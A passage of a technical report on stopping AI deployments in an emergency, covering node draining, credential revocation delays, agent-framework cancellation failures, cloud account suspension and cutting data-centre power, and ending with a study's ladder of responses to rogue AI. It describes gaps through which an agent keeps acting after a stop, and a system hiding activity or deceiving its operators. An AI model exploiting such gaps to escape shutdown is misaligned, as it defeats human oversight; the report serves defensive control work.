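Cordoning and draining can also help preserve evidence if done in the right order. Cordoning is a safe first step because it keeps new work off the machine and leaves the suspect processes and their memory intact. Draining ends those processes and can delete temporary files, so investigators should copy the memory, disk and logs before the machine is drained.

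The operator also has to stop the cluster's autoscaler from removing the drained machine. Autoscalers remove empty nodes to save money, and Kubernetes' *Node Autoscaling* counts a node as empty if it runs only DaemonSet and static pods, which are usually all that remain after a drain. CoreWeave's *Why does the autoscaler remove nodes running active workloads*, a support page from another AI cloud provider, gives a setting that prevents this, `scale-down-disabled`. Google has a setting that delays a node's deletion, but the delay expires after two minutes.

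Automatic repair can be even more destructive. According to Microsoft's *Node auto repair*, Azure first reboots an unhealthy node, which clears its memory. If that fails, Azure reimages the node, which replaces the contents of its system disk. An operator who cuts a suspect machine off from the whole network, as security staff often do, may therefore have only about 10 minutes before the provider starts to erase the evidence. Turning repair off beforehand is safer, as is blocking all the machine's connections except its link to the control plane. At Google, turning repair off doesn't cancel a repair that has already begun.

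## Does revoking credentials stop an agent that is already at work?

After the last model server stops, an agent's program can keep carrying out the steps it already has, as long as other services accept its credentials. Revoking those credentials prevents most new actions, but it often takes effect minutes or hours later than the operator expects. It doesn't cancel work that another service has already accepted.

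The company that runs the model may not be able to revoke the agent's credentials. If a customer runs the agent, the customer or the services the agent uses must revoke them.

### Keys, certificates and role sessions

A program may hold several kinds of credential at once. An API key is a string that the program sends with each request, and it normally works until somebody deletes it. A client certificate proves the program's identity cryptographically until its expiry date. A service account is an identity for a program instead of a person, and usually gives the program tokens that last about an hour. On AWS, a program can also take on a role, which is a named set of permissions, and receive temporary credentials for one session in that role.

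An API key can keep working for minutes after its deletion is confirmed. In ten trials for the security company Aikido, described in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) deleted a Google key and kept sending three to five requests a second. The keys worked for another 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, so a single failed request doesn't prove that a deleted key has stopped working.

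Other Google credentials stopped working sooner in Leon's tests. A newer type of key for the Gemini models took about a minute, and service-account keys took about 5 seconds. Google first declined to fix the longer delay, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so that delay may have shrunk since. Leon advised allowing 30 minutes for revocation to take effect.

According to Kubernetes' *Hardening Guide*, nobody can revoke an individual client certificate, so an attacker who has one can use it until it expires. To cut off access sooner, an administrator has to remove the permissions of the identity named in the certificate.

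AWS also separates a credential from its permissions. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that temporary credentials remain valid until they expire, after 15 minutes to 36 hours. But AWS checks the holder's permissions on every request, so an administrator can make the credentials useless by denying the role all permissions. The change may take a few minutes to spread. If a storage bucket or other resource has its own rule granting access, the administrator needs to add an explicit denial.

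### Why a signed token can work until it expires

Many short-lived tokens are self-contained. Each token lists its holder, purpose and expiry time, and the issuer signs this text with a private key. The receiving service checks the signature with the issuer's public key and compares the expiry time with its own clock. The service does this without contacting the issuer, so the check is fast and works even when the issuer is down. But the check can't detect that someone has cancelled the token.

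Kubernetes supports this kind of check and a stricter one. Each pod normally gets a token for the cluster's API server that lasts an hour by default. Kubernetes has no specific way to invalidate this token, and *Managing Service Accounts* recommends deleting the pod instead. The API server checks whether the pod still exists and rejects the token no later than 60 seconds after the pod's grace period ends, according to *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*. With the usual 30-second grace period, the token stops working at most 90 seconds after the deletion.

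A service outside the cluster that checks only the token's signature and expiry date will keep accepting the token until it expires, even if the pod is gone. To avoid this, the service has to send the token to the API server for checking.

Google Cloud gives similar advice about its service accounts. Nobody can revoke their access tokens, which last up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has extended the limit. The customer can disable the account, which immediately cuts off every program that uses it. A policy that denies the account access also blocks active tokens and leaves the account intact for investigators.

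### How long can access outlast the stop?

The agents in the example deployment hold one-hour tokens. If the issuer stops producing tokens as soon as the emergency stop begins, every agent loses access within 60 minutes. If the operator takes *d* minutes to shut off the issuer, an agent could renew its token just before the shutoff, so the limit becomes *d* + 60 minutes.

Most of the agents would lose access in less than an hour. Suppose each one renews its token when 10 minutes remain, and the renewals are spread evenly over time. When the issuer stops issuing tokens, the existing ones have between 10 and 60 minutes left, or 35 on average. Half an hour later, about 60% of the agents still have access.

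This limit fails if an agent can exchange its token for a longer-lasting credential. AWS lets a program exchange an identity token from an outside issuer for a role session. The session lasts one hour by default, but the role's settings can allow up to 12. An agent that makes the exchange in the 59th minute could still have AWS access almost 13 hours after receiving its token. The operator can deny the role access, but only if somebody knows the agents use it.

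Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay. With 5-minute tokens, every agent would lose access within 5 minutes of the issuer stopping, even at services the operator can't reach. But the issuer would have to handle about 12 times as many renewals, and an accidental outage of more than 5 minutes would stop every agent. That is probably a good trade for agents that can spend money or delete data, but it may not be for an agent that a hospital depends on.

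### How revoked access comes back

Automatic renewal can undo a revocation, much as a controller replaces a deleted pod. AWS has a button that revokes a role's active sessions. According to *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button denies access to sessions that began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. Later sessions are unaffected. This works well when a credential has leaked, because the thief loses access and legitimate users can sign in again. But an agent that is still allowed to assume the role can also start a new session, with no human involved. To keep it out, the operator must deny the role all permissions or remove the agent's right to assume it.

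Revoking an access token does little if the program holds the key used to request new ones. According to Google Cloud, its command-line tool periodically uses a service account's private key to request new access tokens. The key works until somebody disables or deletes it.

In Kubernetes, deleting a pod cancels its token, but a replacement pod may start with a new token, so the operator has to prevent replacements first. Kubernetes can also keep a token that never expires in a record called a Secret. Deleting the Secret cancels the token, but if the Git repository contains that record, the GitOps program will recreate it and the control plane will fill it with a new token.

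Staff can make the same mistake by following the usual procedure for a leaked credential. Google generally advises creating a new credential, delivering it to every service that needs it and then revoking the old one. This keeps the service running, but in an emergency stop it also gives the agent a working key.

### Revoking a chain of delegated access

Agents can pass work to other agents, and each may obtain its own credentials. Cancelling the first agent's token doesn't necessarily cancel the others.

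AWS lets a program in one role take on another, a process called role chaining. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* gives a one-hour limit for a session obtained this way. The limit applies to each session, so a program that keeps switching roles could have access for more than an hour.

A label called a source identity makes it easier to stop the whole chain. The company sets it when the first session begins. Nobody can change it after that, and it carries over to each later role. A policy that denies requests with that label can block every session in the chain without affecting other users of the same roles, as long as the administrator applies it to each role involved. The session's ordinary name is less useful because it can change from one role to the next. The company has to start using source identities before an emergency, and they have no effect on services outside AWS.

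### Do stop commands in agent frameworks work?

Operators can also try to stop the agent's program directly. Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library that connects a model to its tools and provides commands to pause, cancel or time out a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these commands in six widely used open-source frameworks. The basic tests used no AI model. Each ran a small program that logged an action, so Khan could see whether the action happened after the framework had reported a stop.

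| Framework | Action after a reported cancellation? | Action after a timeout? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes, with a blocking tool | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, with a blocking tool | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, with a blocking tool | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, with a blocking tool | No; it rejects timeouts on tools it can't interrupt |
| CrewAI | Yes, with a blocking tool | Yes, but it reports the timeout only after the action |
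| LangGraph.js | Yes, even without a blocking tool | Yes |

A blocking tool here is one that runs on a separate thread and can't be interrupted. The framework reports that it has cancelled the run, but the tool finishes anyway. Khan found that tools written to be interruptible stopped properly in three of the frameworks. An operator can't tell from the cancel command which kind of tool is running. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan used one from the programming language.

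Khan's comparison also included Temporal, a system for running long workflows. A task that regularly reported its progress to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped, while a task that sent no reports completed its action. Developers can make cancellation much more reliable by writing tools that check for it, although an action may already be under way when the tool checks.

Approval pauses also failed. Five of the frameworks can wait for a person's decision before continuing, but in all five the pause stopped only one branch of the work. An action in a parallel branch of the same step went ahead while the person was still deciding, so a rejection came too late to stop it. In one demonstration, a web request reached its destination about half a second before the scripted rejection.

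Khan then ran 1,200 trials with four real models, and an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of them. This happened in 133 of the 300 trials with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. The framework let the action through whenever a model requested parallel actions, and the results differed because some models did this more often than others.

These rates are weak evidence of how often the failure happens in ordinary use, because Khan chose three tasks likely to trigger it. On a separate benchmark of retail and airline customer service, the models mostly took consequential actions one at a time, although GPT-4o requested two or more together in 9 of 52 batches. Newer models may behave differently. The results for the frameworks are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on a model and Khan reproduced them in at least three environments.

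Khan found 13 public reports of related failures. Two involved cancellation, including a LlamaIndex program that ran to completion after being cancelled. None described an action taken during an approval pause, although users might not notice such an action.

Khan's solution is SoundGate, a separate program that checks every action before it takes effect. In 1,200 trials with SoundGate, no action went ahead during the pause. SoundGate added about a millisecond to each action on the customer-service benchmark. Khan designed both the gate and the tests. The gate can block only actions that pass through it, so a tool with a direct connection to a payment service could bypass it.

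### When every check succeeds and the action still happens

An agent's work can still have effects later, even if its program stops immediately. Queued messages and scheduled jobs may still run, another company's service may still send a callback (an automatic message that starts the next step), or another agent may continue a part of the task it has already accepted. These effects often don't require the original agent's token, because the program that completes the work has its own credentials.

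Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give a counterexample to the usual checks. An agent makes a reservation with an outside provider and puts a message in a queue. A remote worker, a program that handles such messages for several agents, can use the message to turn the reservation into a completed action. The operator then takes three steps:

1. The operator cancels the task and receives a successful response.
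2. The operator revokes the agent's token.
3. The operator confirms that the agent's process has ended.

All three steps succeed, but the queue already has the message. The worker picks it up and completes the action.

A successful cancellation response, a revoked token or an ended process doesn't by itself show that all of an agent's work has stopped. The cancellation response may only mean that a service has accepted the request. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, two standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, don't guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped. Credentials derived from a revoked token may still be valid, and work that a process has sent elsewhere may continue after the process ends.

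Shutting down the remote worker would prevent the action but could also stop legitimate work for other agents, while leaving it running could let it complete the cancelled agent's work. A precise stop requires distinguishing the cancelled agent's work from the other agents' work.

### Zhu and Wang's protocol

Zhu and Wang propose a way to retire one original source of authority, which they call a root, and confirm that nothing can still act on it. In the example, the root could be the company's permission for a group of agents to place orders. Each root has a version number, and every task records which version of which root authorises it.

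A central ledger retires the root by marking version 1 as retired. In the same operation, it records a fixed list of the services the agents' work could reach and the messages the agents have already sent. After this, nobody can issue or delegate new permissions under version 1, but a task that already has permission can still use it.

The system identifies the tasks, credentials and scheduled jobs that rely on version 1. A shared worker may continue a task if another current root independently authorises it, but the system has to recheck the permission and record the switch. A task that needed both roots can't continue under the second alone.

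Every service where an action could take effect installs a fence, a rule that rejects version 1. The services can't all install their fences at the same instant, so some may accept a few more actions after the root is retired. Each service must produce a receipt for every such action and for every action that was still pending when the root was retired.

The shutdown must account for messages in transit, because two services could each report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them. Each message has a unique identifier, since a simple count would stay the same if one message were lost and another duplicated. For every message on the ledger's list, a listed service must accept it, a fence must reject it or it must expire under an enforced deadline.

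**Combine the reports.** Each service signs a report, and a verifier compares the reports with the ledger's list. It returns one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent* means that the retired root can't authorise any further action at the listed services.
- *Not-Quiescent* means that there is evidence of something still open, such as a live task or an unaccounted-for message.
- *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

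A timeout never turns either of the last two into a success. In many shutdown procedures, by contrast, an operator may take silence to mean that everything has stopped.

### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases, and all 17 had the expected outcome. The most useful cases compare ways of stopping the same delayed action. A separate process scheduled the action, acknowledged a request to cancel it and then attempted it anyway.

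| Measures taken | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancellation, with the root retired | 1 of 1 |
| Cancellation, with the root retired and a fence at the receiving service | 0 of 2 |

The fence made the difference. It also held after a restart and, in a separate case, with a process that had loaded its information before the root was retired. The verdict was Indeterminate when a service gave no usable evidence or a fence was missing.

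A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered recorded traces of the tests in 44 ways, for example by moving a message so that it came after the root's retirement, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that they wouldn't expose the changes. The checker rejected all 44.

These tests used a small reference program. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and wrote both the program and the checker. The actions were harmless records on a local system, with no cloud provider, payment service or email service involved. The tests support the claim that a fence can stop an action that cancellation misses, but they don't show that commercial services could supply the fences and receipts.

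The protocol also covers only the services on its list. Its mathematical proof of safety assumes that the list is complete and that every relevant action passes through a service with a working fence, so the guarantee doesn't cover a forgotten connection to another service. If a listed service can't report its pending work or install a fence, the verdict may stay Indeterminate forever.

The protocol also does not undo earlier actions. If a service accepted a payment before installing its fence, the payment stands, and the company has to arrange any refund separately.

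### Revocation in the example deployment

Suppose the example company runs the agents itself. The agents use the company's order system, an outside email provider and a queue whose worker has its own key. The order system checks every token with the issuer, while the email provider checks only the signature and expiry time. The company shuts off the issuer, disables the agents' accounts and pauses the worker. The staff doing this need credentials that the revocation doesn't cover.

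| Service | When the agents lose access | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Order system | As soon as it learns that the accounts are disabled | Accepted orders continue to the warehouse |
| Email provider | Up to 60 minutes after the issuer stops | Emails scheduled for later still go out |
| Queue | When the operator blocks new messages, or up to 60 minutes later if it checks tokens as the email provider does | Waiting messages resume when somebody restarts the worker |

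The operator can reduce what remains by holding the accepted orders and asking the email provider to cancel scheduled messages. The operator should also move messages waiting in the queue to separate storage, to preserve them as evidence and keep them from running when the worker restarts. If the email provider can't confirm what it still has scheduled, Zhu and Wang's verdict would be Indeterminate, even after the last token has expired.

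Re-enabling an account too soon after a stop may allow tokens issued before the stop to work again. Google Cloud tells customers to wait at least 60 minutes after disabling a service account before they re-enable it, or longer if they have extended the token lifetime. The person who resets the stop therefore has to know the longest lifetime of any credential the agents could have obtained, including the 12-hour role session that an agent might have received in exchange for its one-hour token.

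## What stops when a cloud account is suspended?

When a cloud provider suspends an account, it generally shuts down every machine in the account and locks the customer out, but keeps the stored data for weeks or months. Suspension stops work in that account that narrower measures miss, such as training runs, batch jobs and an engineer's forgotten test copy. Copies of the model in other accounts keep running.

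People often confuse suspension with a customer closing its own account, the customer or the provider cutting off billing, or a company applying a rule that denies every action in an account. A deny rule leaves running machines on, so a company that mistook it for a suspension could think it had stopped a model that was still answering requests.

The providers also divide their services differently. An AWS customer can group many accounts into an organisation and control them from one management account. The nearest equivalent to an AWS account is a project on Google Cloud and a subscription on Microsoft Azure.

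| Action | Running machines | Stored data | Time limit for undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer closes an AWS account | Stop | Kept, but out of reach | 90 days |
| AWS suspends an account | Normally stop | Kept; nobody can delete it | 30 days to reinstate it, then 60 to reopen it |
| Customer shuts down a Google project | Stop | Mostly kept; some files may go at once | 30 days |
| Google suspends a project | Stop | Kept, but out of reach | Google marks it for deletion after nine months |
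| Customer disables billing on a Google project | Stop | Google may delete some of it | No fixed limit |
| Microsoft disables an Azure subscription | Stop | Read-only, but the customer can delete it | 1 to 90 days, depending on its type |
| Company denies all actions in an AWS account | Keep running | Kept | None |

### Closing an account

Closing an AWS account is a slow way to stop a model. AWS warns that closure can take several hours to reach every region and service. The owner of a standalone account also has to sign in to the website as the root user, the account's most powerful identity, and close the account there, because AWS has no command that would let a script do it.

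A company can use a script to close accounts in its AWS organisation, but it can close only 10% of them in any 30 days, or 10 accounts if that is more. A company with 200 accounts could close 20. By default, AWS prevents these accounts from closing themselves, so someone with authority over the whole organisation has to do it.

According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, a project becomes unusable as soon as the customer shuts it down. Google may also immediately and permanently delete any storage that lacks "soft delete", a setting that keeps deleted files for a while. A company that kept its only copy of a model's weights in such storage could accidentally destroy them by shutting down the project.

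After an AWS account is closed, requests from other accounts that had permission to use it should fail, but those permissions work again if the owner reopens the account. An agent in another account could therefore regain access without new approval.

### Suspension and unpaid bills

Google can suspend a project for breaking its terms of service, and a billing account for missed payments or suspected fraud. Suspending a billing account also suspends everything attached to it, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, so one overdue bill could stop several unrelated projects. A customer can appeal a project's suspension, and Google says it usually replies within two business days.

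If AWS suspends an account for non-payment, it automatically reactivates the services once the customer pays the overdue bill by credit card, usually within minutes. An employee in the finance department could therefore bring a dangerous model back online without knowing it, just by paying an old invoice. If AWS suspended the account for another reason, it reviews the case before reactivating the services.

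A customer can also disable billing on a Google Cloud project, which stops its paid services. Google doesn't allow this while the project has a committed-use discount, a lower price in return for a promise to keep using the service. Companies that run many GPUs around the clock are likely to have such discounts, so this method may be unavailable to the largest AI services. Another drawback is that disabling billing also shuts down machines in other projects if they depend on the first project's network.

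AWS began offering spending limits to some customers in 2026. When a project reaches its limit, AWS stops all its resources but preserves the data for 90 days. An optional control acts on the most expensive resources about four days earlier. If these include reserved capacity for a customer's fine-tuned model, AWS deletes both the capacity and the model's weights, so the customer has to retrain the model. The same control can stop a database, but the database restarts automatically after seven days. These limits help contain runaway costs, but a company shouldn't rely on them to stop a dangerous model.

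### A rule that denies every action

A service control policy is a rule that limits what users and programs in an organisation's accounts may do on AWS. It binds even an account's root user, and nobody inside the account can lift it. This makes it good for keeping a system off after it has been shut down, but it doesn't stop anything already running. AWS's *Suspended OU* describes a holding area for accounts being taken out of use, and advises stopping their running resources separately.

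In the example deployment, all 40 copies would keep answering requests under such a rule, because a server that has loaded the model's weights doesn't need AWS's permission to compute. Kubernetes could usually replace a deleted pod too, since its commands don't go through AWS's permission system.

It is less clear whether the rule would stop a node autoscaler from renting more machines. AWS's guide to spending limits warns that a similar rule prevents automatic scaling from launching machines. But AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* says that these policies do not affect service-linked roles, the identities that some AWS services use to act in a customer's account. A company would have to test its own autoscaler to find out.

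The rule also doesn't apply to the management account or to users from outside the organisation. If a storage bucket's own settings let a partner company read the weights, the partner can still copy them. Switching off service control policies for the whole organisation detaches all of them, and switching the feature back on doesn't reattach them.

### Reinstatement does not restart everything

On 19 May 2026, Google wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' applications. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives Railway's timeline. Railway regained access to its account about 20 minutes after the first alarm, but its machines were still off and its disks were unavailable. The disks took until 23:54 UTC to recover and the network until about 01:30. The outage lasted about eight hours.

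Railway also had programs on AWS and on its own hardware. These kept running, but users could no longer reach them because the software that directed traffic to them relied on a list of addresses from a system at Google. Users got error messages once the stored copies of that list expired. An AI service in the same position would appear to be off while its GPUs kept processing batch jobs.

Railway's systems came back with a backlog of queued deployments, which staff released gradually to avoid an overload. Suspending an account can therefore delay queued work without cancelling it. Railway described the suspension as an automated action that affected many accounts. Google gave no public explanation, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

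### The UniSuper deletion

Deletion can take much longer to reverse. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted a private cloud (a set of machines reserved for one customer) that belonged to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. The fund had more than 647,000 members, and its services were down for nearly two weeks, PC Gamer reported.

According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google's staff left one setting blank when they created UniSuper's private cloud in early 2023. The software filled in a term of one year and deleted the private cloud when the year ended. UniSuper received no warning because the software warned customers only about deletions they had requested.

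According to Google's review, UniSuper's account, its other private clouds and its backups in Google's storage service all survived, contrary to some reports that Google had deleted the entire account. In an earlier joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said it had kept duplicates in two locations and lost both, because both belonged to the deleted subscription. It recovered using its backups at Google and others kept with a different provider.

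Any backup that protects a company from an accident can also be used to restart a model that the company wants to keep off.

### Customers of a model platform

A company that uses another company's model has an account with the platform that serves the model, and suspending that account cuts off only that customer. But suspending the cloud account in which a developer runs its model servers can stop the model for all the customers those servers supply.

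Amazon Bedrock is an AWS platform that offers models from several developers. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS may email a customer about a suspected violation, and may suspend the customer's access to any model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply. *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* gives AWS a similar power over customers who run their own customised versions of Amazon's Nova models. A company can also set an organisation-wide rule that blocks its own staff from using any Bedrock model except those named in the rule.

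Disabling a customer's billing may not stop its agents. If a customer disables billing for the Gemini models in Google AI Studio, Google moves the project to a free tier, which still allows requests to certain models up to a limit. An agent using one of those models could keep working at a lower rate.

Bedrock also serves models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If either developer closed its own cloud account, that alone wouldn't stop the copies AWS runs. The developer would have to ask AWS to withdraw them, and would need help from AWS or the customers to investigate. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all requests and answers for up to 30 days, except those of some exempt customers, but doesn't share them with Anthropic.

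A customer that loses access to a model on one platform may find the same model on another. If the customer's software automatically tries a second provider when requests fail, the interruption could last only seconds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use and found that commercial technology already supported 15 of them. A platform's controls can still work after a customer fine-tunes a model to remove its built-in safeguards, but they don't work when the customer runs an open-weight model on its own hardware.

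### Stopping quickly and keeping the evidence

Shutting down an account's machines erases whatever is in their memory, including an agent's unfinished work. It can also lock investigators out of the disks. Tanveer116004 (2026), a Google customer whose project was suspended over suspected hijacking, reported being unable to read its logs or replace its keys.

A company that has closed its AWS account must reopen it to reach the contents. On Azure, stored files remain readable, but copying a virtual machine's disk requires reactivating the subscription, according to Akinbade (2025), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum. Investigators who need this evidence therefore have to restore the account or subscription, which also makes it possible to restart the model.

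The providers differ in how well they protect evidence from tampering. Neither the customer nor AWS's support staff can delete anything in a suspended AWS account. According to the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, customers could still delete resources in a disabled subscription, so an insider or intruder with the right permissions could destroy the logs.

A slower method that preserves more evidence is to make the account read-only, which AWS suggests doing before a security review. This prevents most changes while investigators copy what they need, but the model keeps running in the meantime. Copying a terabyte of weights over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes at least 13 minutes. That delay is acceptable if the model has produced some odd answers, but not if it is helping an attack on a hospital.

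The company can avoid most of this delay by keeping a copy of the weights in a separate account and continuously sending its logs there. AWS's own audit trails keep recording after an account closes unless the customer has deleted them, but they cover activity in the account rather than what the model wrote. The separate copy also protects against the providers' deletion deadlines, which could otherwise put a company in breach of a duty to preserve weights like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. The separate account needs a rule against starting machines, because otherwise anyone with access could run the model there.

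### The example deployment

Suppose the two clusters are in separate AWS accounts in one organisation. If the company closes only the first account, the second cluster takes over about a minute after the first stops responding. The second cluster is already running 20 copies of the model and tries to start 20 more. If the weights are stored only in the closed account, the new copies can't load them, and the service continues at half its usual size. If the second account stores the weights too, users may hardly notice the closure.

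A better approach is to apply the deny rule to both accounts, exempting one emergency role, and then use that role to shut down every GPU machine. Without the exemption, the rule would also block the staff trying to stop the model. Afterwards, ordinary users and programs in those accounts can't rent replacements. The company still has to check the autoscaler's exemption and any deployment program in a third account, because such a program could build a new cluster from the Git repository. Agents outside the cluster keep their access until their tokens expire or someone revokes them.

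If the second cluster is with another provider, AWS's rules don't apply to it, and the company needs a separate way to stop it and staff who have access there.

Reopening a closed account can restart the model. Services that were running before the closure resume, according to the University of Illinois' *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Closing an Account*, and AWS says this can take up to 24 hours. If the desired state is still 40 copies, the model could return in the middle of the night. Before asking AWS to reopen the account, the company should set the number of copies to zero in the Git repository and make sure the Git tool will enforce it. The cluster may still start some copies before the tool's first check, so an operator should be watching when the account reopens.

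## Can cutting the power serve as the last resort?

A model can't run without electricity, so cutting the power looks like the one shutdown method that no software could undo. How well it works depends on who cuts the power and where. Staff inside a data centre can turn off a server, a row of racks or a whole room in seconds. If a utility disconnects the building, the servers normally keep running, first on batteries and then on generators, possibly for days.

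### From the grid to the server

Electricity usually reaches a large data centre through a substation, often over two separate lines. It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries that takes over within milliseconds if the incoming power fails. The UPS feeds distribution panels, which power the rows of server racks.

The batteries typically last 5 to 10 minutes at full load. That is enough, because diesel generators usually start and take over within a minute. Many sites store enough fuel for one to three days and have contracts for more, so they can run without the grid for as long as deliveries continue and the engines keep working.

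| Point of disconnection | Who controls it | What loses power | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility's lines | The utility | The building's grid supply | Every server, on batteries and then generators |
| The utility's lines and the generators | The utility and the data centre's operator | The whole building, once the batteries run out | Every server, for 5 to 10 minutes |
| Emergency power-off | The data centre's operator | A room or zone, at once | Other rooms |
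| Circuit breakers for a row | The data centre's operator | The racks in that row | Racks with their own batteries, for a few minutes |
| A server's remote power control | Whoever manages the server | One server | The small processor that can switch it back on |

Opening one breaker often leaves a server running, because most servers have two power supplies on separate circuits so that one can fail without stopping the machine. An operator has to open both breakers. Remote power control is quicker. It uses a management processor that stays on as long as the rack has power, so staff can switch off a server without entering the building, but anyone else who can log in to that processor can switch the server back on.

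The company in the example deployment rents its machines, so it controls none of these points. It can stop a virtual machine through the provider's software, which ends the model server but leaves the physical machine on. The ten nodes would draw roughly 100 kilowatts, so shutting down a whole 50-megawatt building would cut off about 500 times as much load as the company wanted to stop.

Some AI sites don't depend on the grid. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that dozens of temporary gas turbines power the expansion of Colossus. Cutting the power there would mean stopping the turbines or shutting off the gas. On-site gas plants also fail when nobody intends it. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* describes developers damaging their turbines because they lack expertise, and mentions the risk of pipeline constraints.

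### Data centres that left the grid and kept running

At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in the utility Dominion's service area, mostly in Virginia, led data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts to switch to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such transfer that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. The American Public Power Association reports that demand on PJM's system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, with 1,099 megawatts of the drop coming in a second wave. According to PJM, similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 involved about 1,500 megawatts each.

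NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found in its *Incident Review* of the 2024 event that the data centres had switched themselves to backup in response to voltage disturbances. The utility had not cut them off. Power Magazine explains that data centres set their equipment to react early because switching to batteries costs nothing, whereas a rack losing power is very expensive. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) describes a "3 strikes you're out" approach, in which repeated voltage dips make a site leave the grid. The site may then stay on backup until staff reconnect it.

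These events are strong evidence that backup power works at many sites at once, since a UPS responds to a voltage drop in much the same way whether it was caused by a fault or by a utility opening a switch. They are weaker evidence of how long a site could run without the grid, because grid power was available again almost immediately. No site had to last a week with the utility keeping the supply off and the authorities turning back fuel trucks.

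A sudden cut can also disturb the grid, because power stations briefly produce more than customers use. In 2024 the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled within about four minutes. In 2026 PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits. A utility could probably disconnect one large site without trouble, but it should warn the grid operator first if the site draws a gigawatt.

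### The emergency power-off button

An emergency power-off control (EPO) is a button, usually near the exit of a computer room, that cuts power to the equipment and the cooling. It is meant for fires, floods and electric shocks, and lets firefighters enter without working among live machines.

The US rules on these controls come from the National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt, sometimes with changes. Article 645 gives computer rooms more flexible wiring rules if they meet certain conditions. One condition is a means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment and the cooling, with controls that staff and firefighters can easily reach. It must also disconnect the UPS batteries from the equipment they supply, so an EPO shuts down equipment that would keep running on batteries if only the utility power were cut.

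Not every data centre has a power-off button. An operator can wire a room under the Code's ordinary rules instead of Article 645. The article also lets sites with critical operations omit the remote controls if they have an approved procedure for cutting the power, qualified staff always available to carry it out, and suitable systems for detecting and putting out fires. Anyone writing an emergency plan that relies on the button should first check that the site has one.

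Pressing the button stops every program in the room mid-task. Servers lose any data they haven't yet written to disk, databases may need repair, and disks and power supplies that have run for years sometimes fail to start again. Cutting the power also erases any evidence in GPU memory. A controlled stop, which ends the programs before cutting the power, avoids most of this damage but takes longer.

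Operators dislike emergency power-off buttons mainly because of accidental shutdowns. Someone may mistake a button for a door release or bump it with a ladder, and faulty wiring or careless maintenance can trip the circuit when nobody is near it. A hinged cover, a clear label and an alarm that sounds when someone lifts the cover reduce the risk of accidental presses.

An emergency power off (EPO) button keeps a service off fairly well. It usually trips circuit breakers that stay open until someone closes them by hand, so no controller in the cluster can reverse it. But it cannot check who pressed it, and it shuts down every customer's equipment in the room.

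### Brown University's ladder of responses

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting its electricity. The study, from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, considers the sites where models are used, which are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites where they are trained.

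They place a power cut at the end of a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect from the network or revoke credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
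| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Many private firms have to act, and one missed connection is enough to defeat it |
| 6 | Disconnect from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

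Forcibly disconnecting a site from the network would leave the model running but unable to reach anyone outside, and any firm that restored a line would undo it. Disconnection is still probably a better first move than cutting the grid supply, because after a power cut the agent could keep acting on other people's systems until the site's batteries ran out.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the first five rungs might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system may have turned its own credentials and monitoring against its operators. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control. We can't assume these failures are independent, because a capable system could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge. But this also counts against the sixth rung, since a system that had deceived everyone who could order a shutdown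 might well deceive the officials who would order the power cut.

#### The scenario

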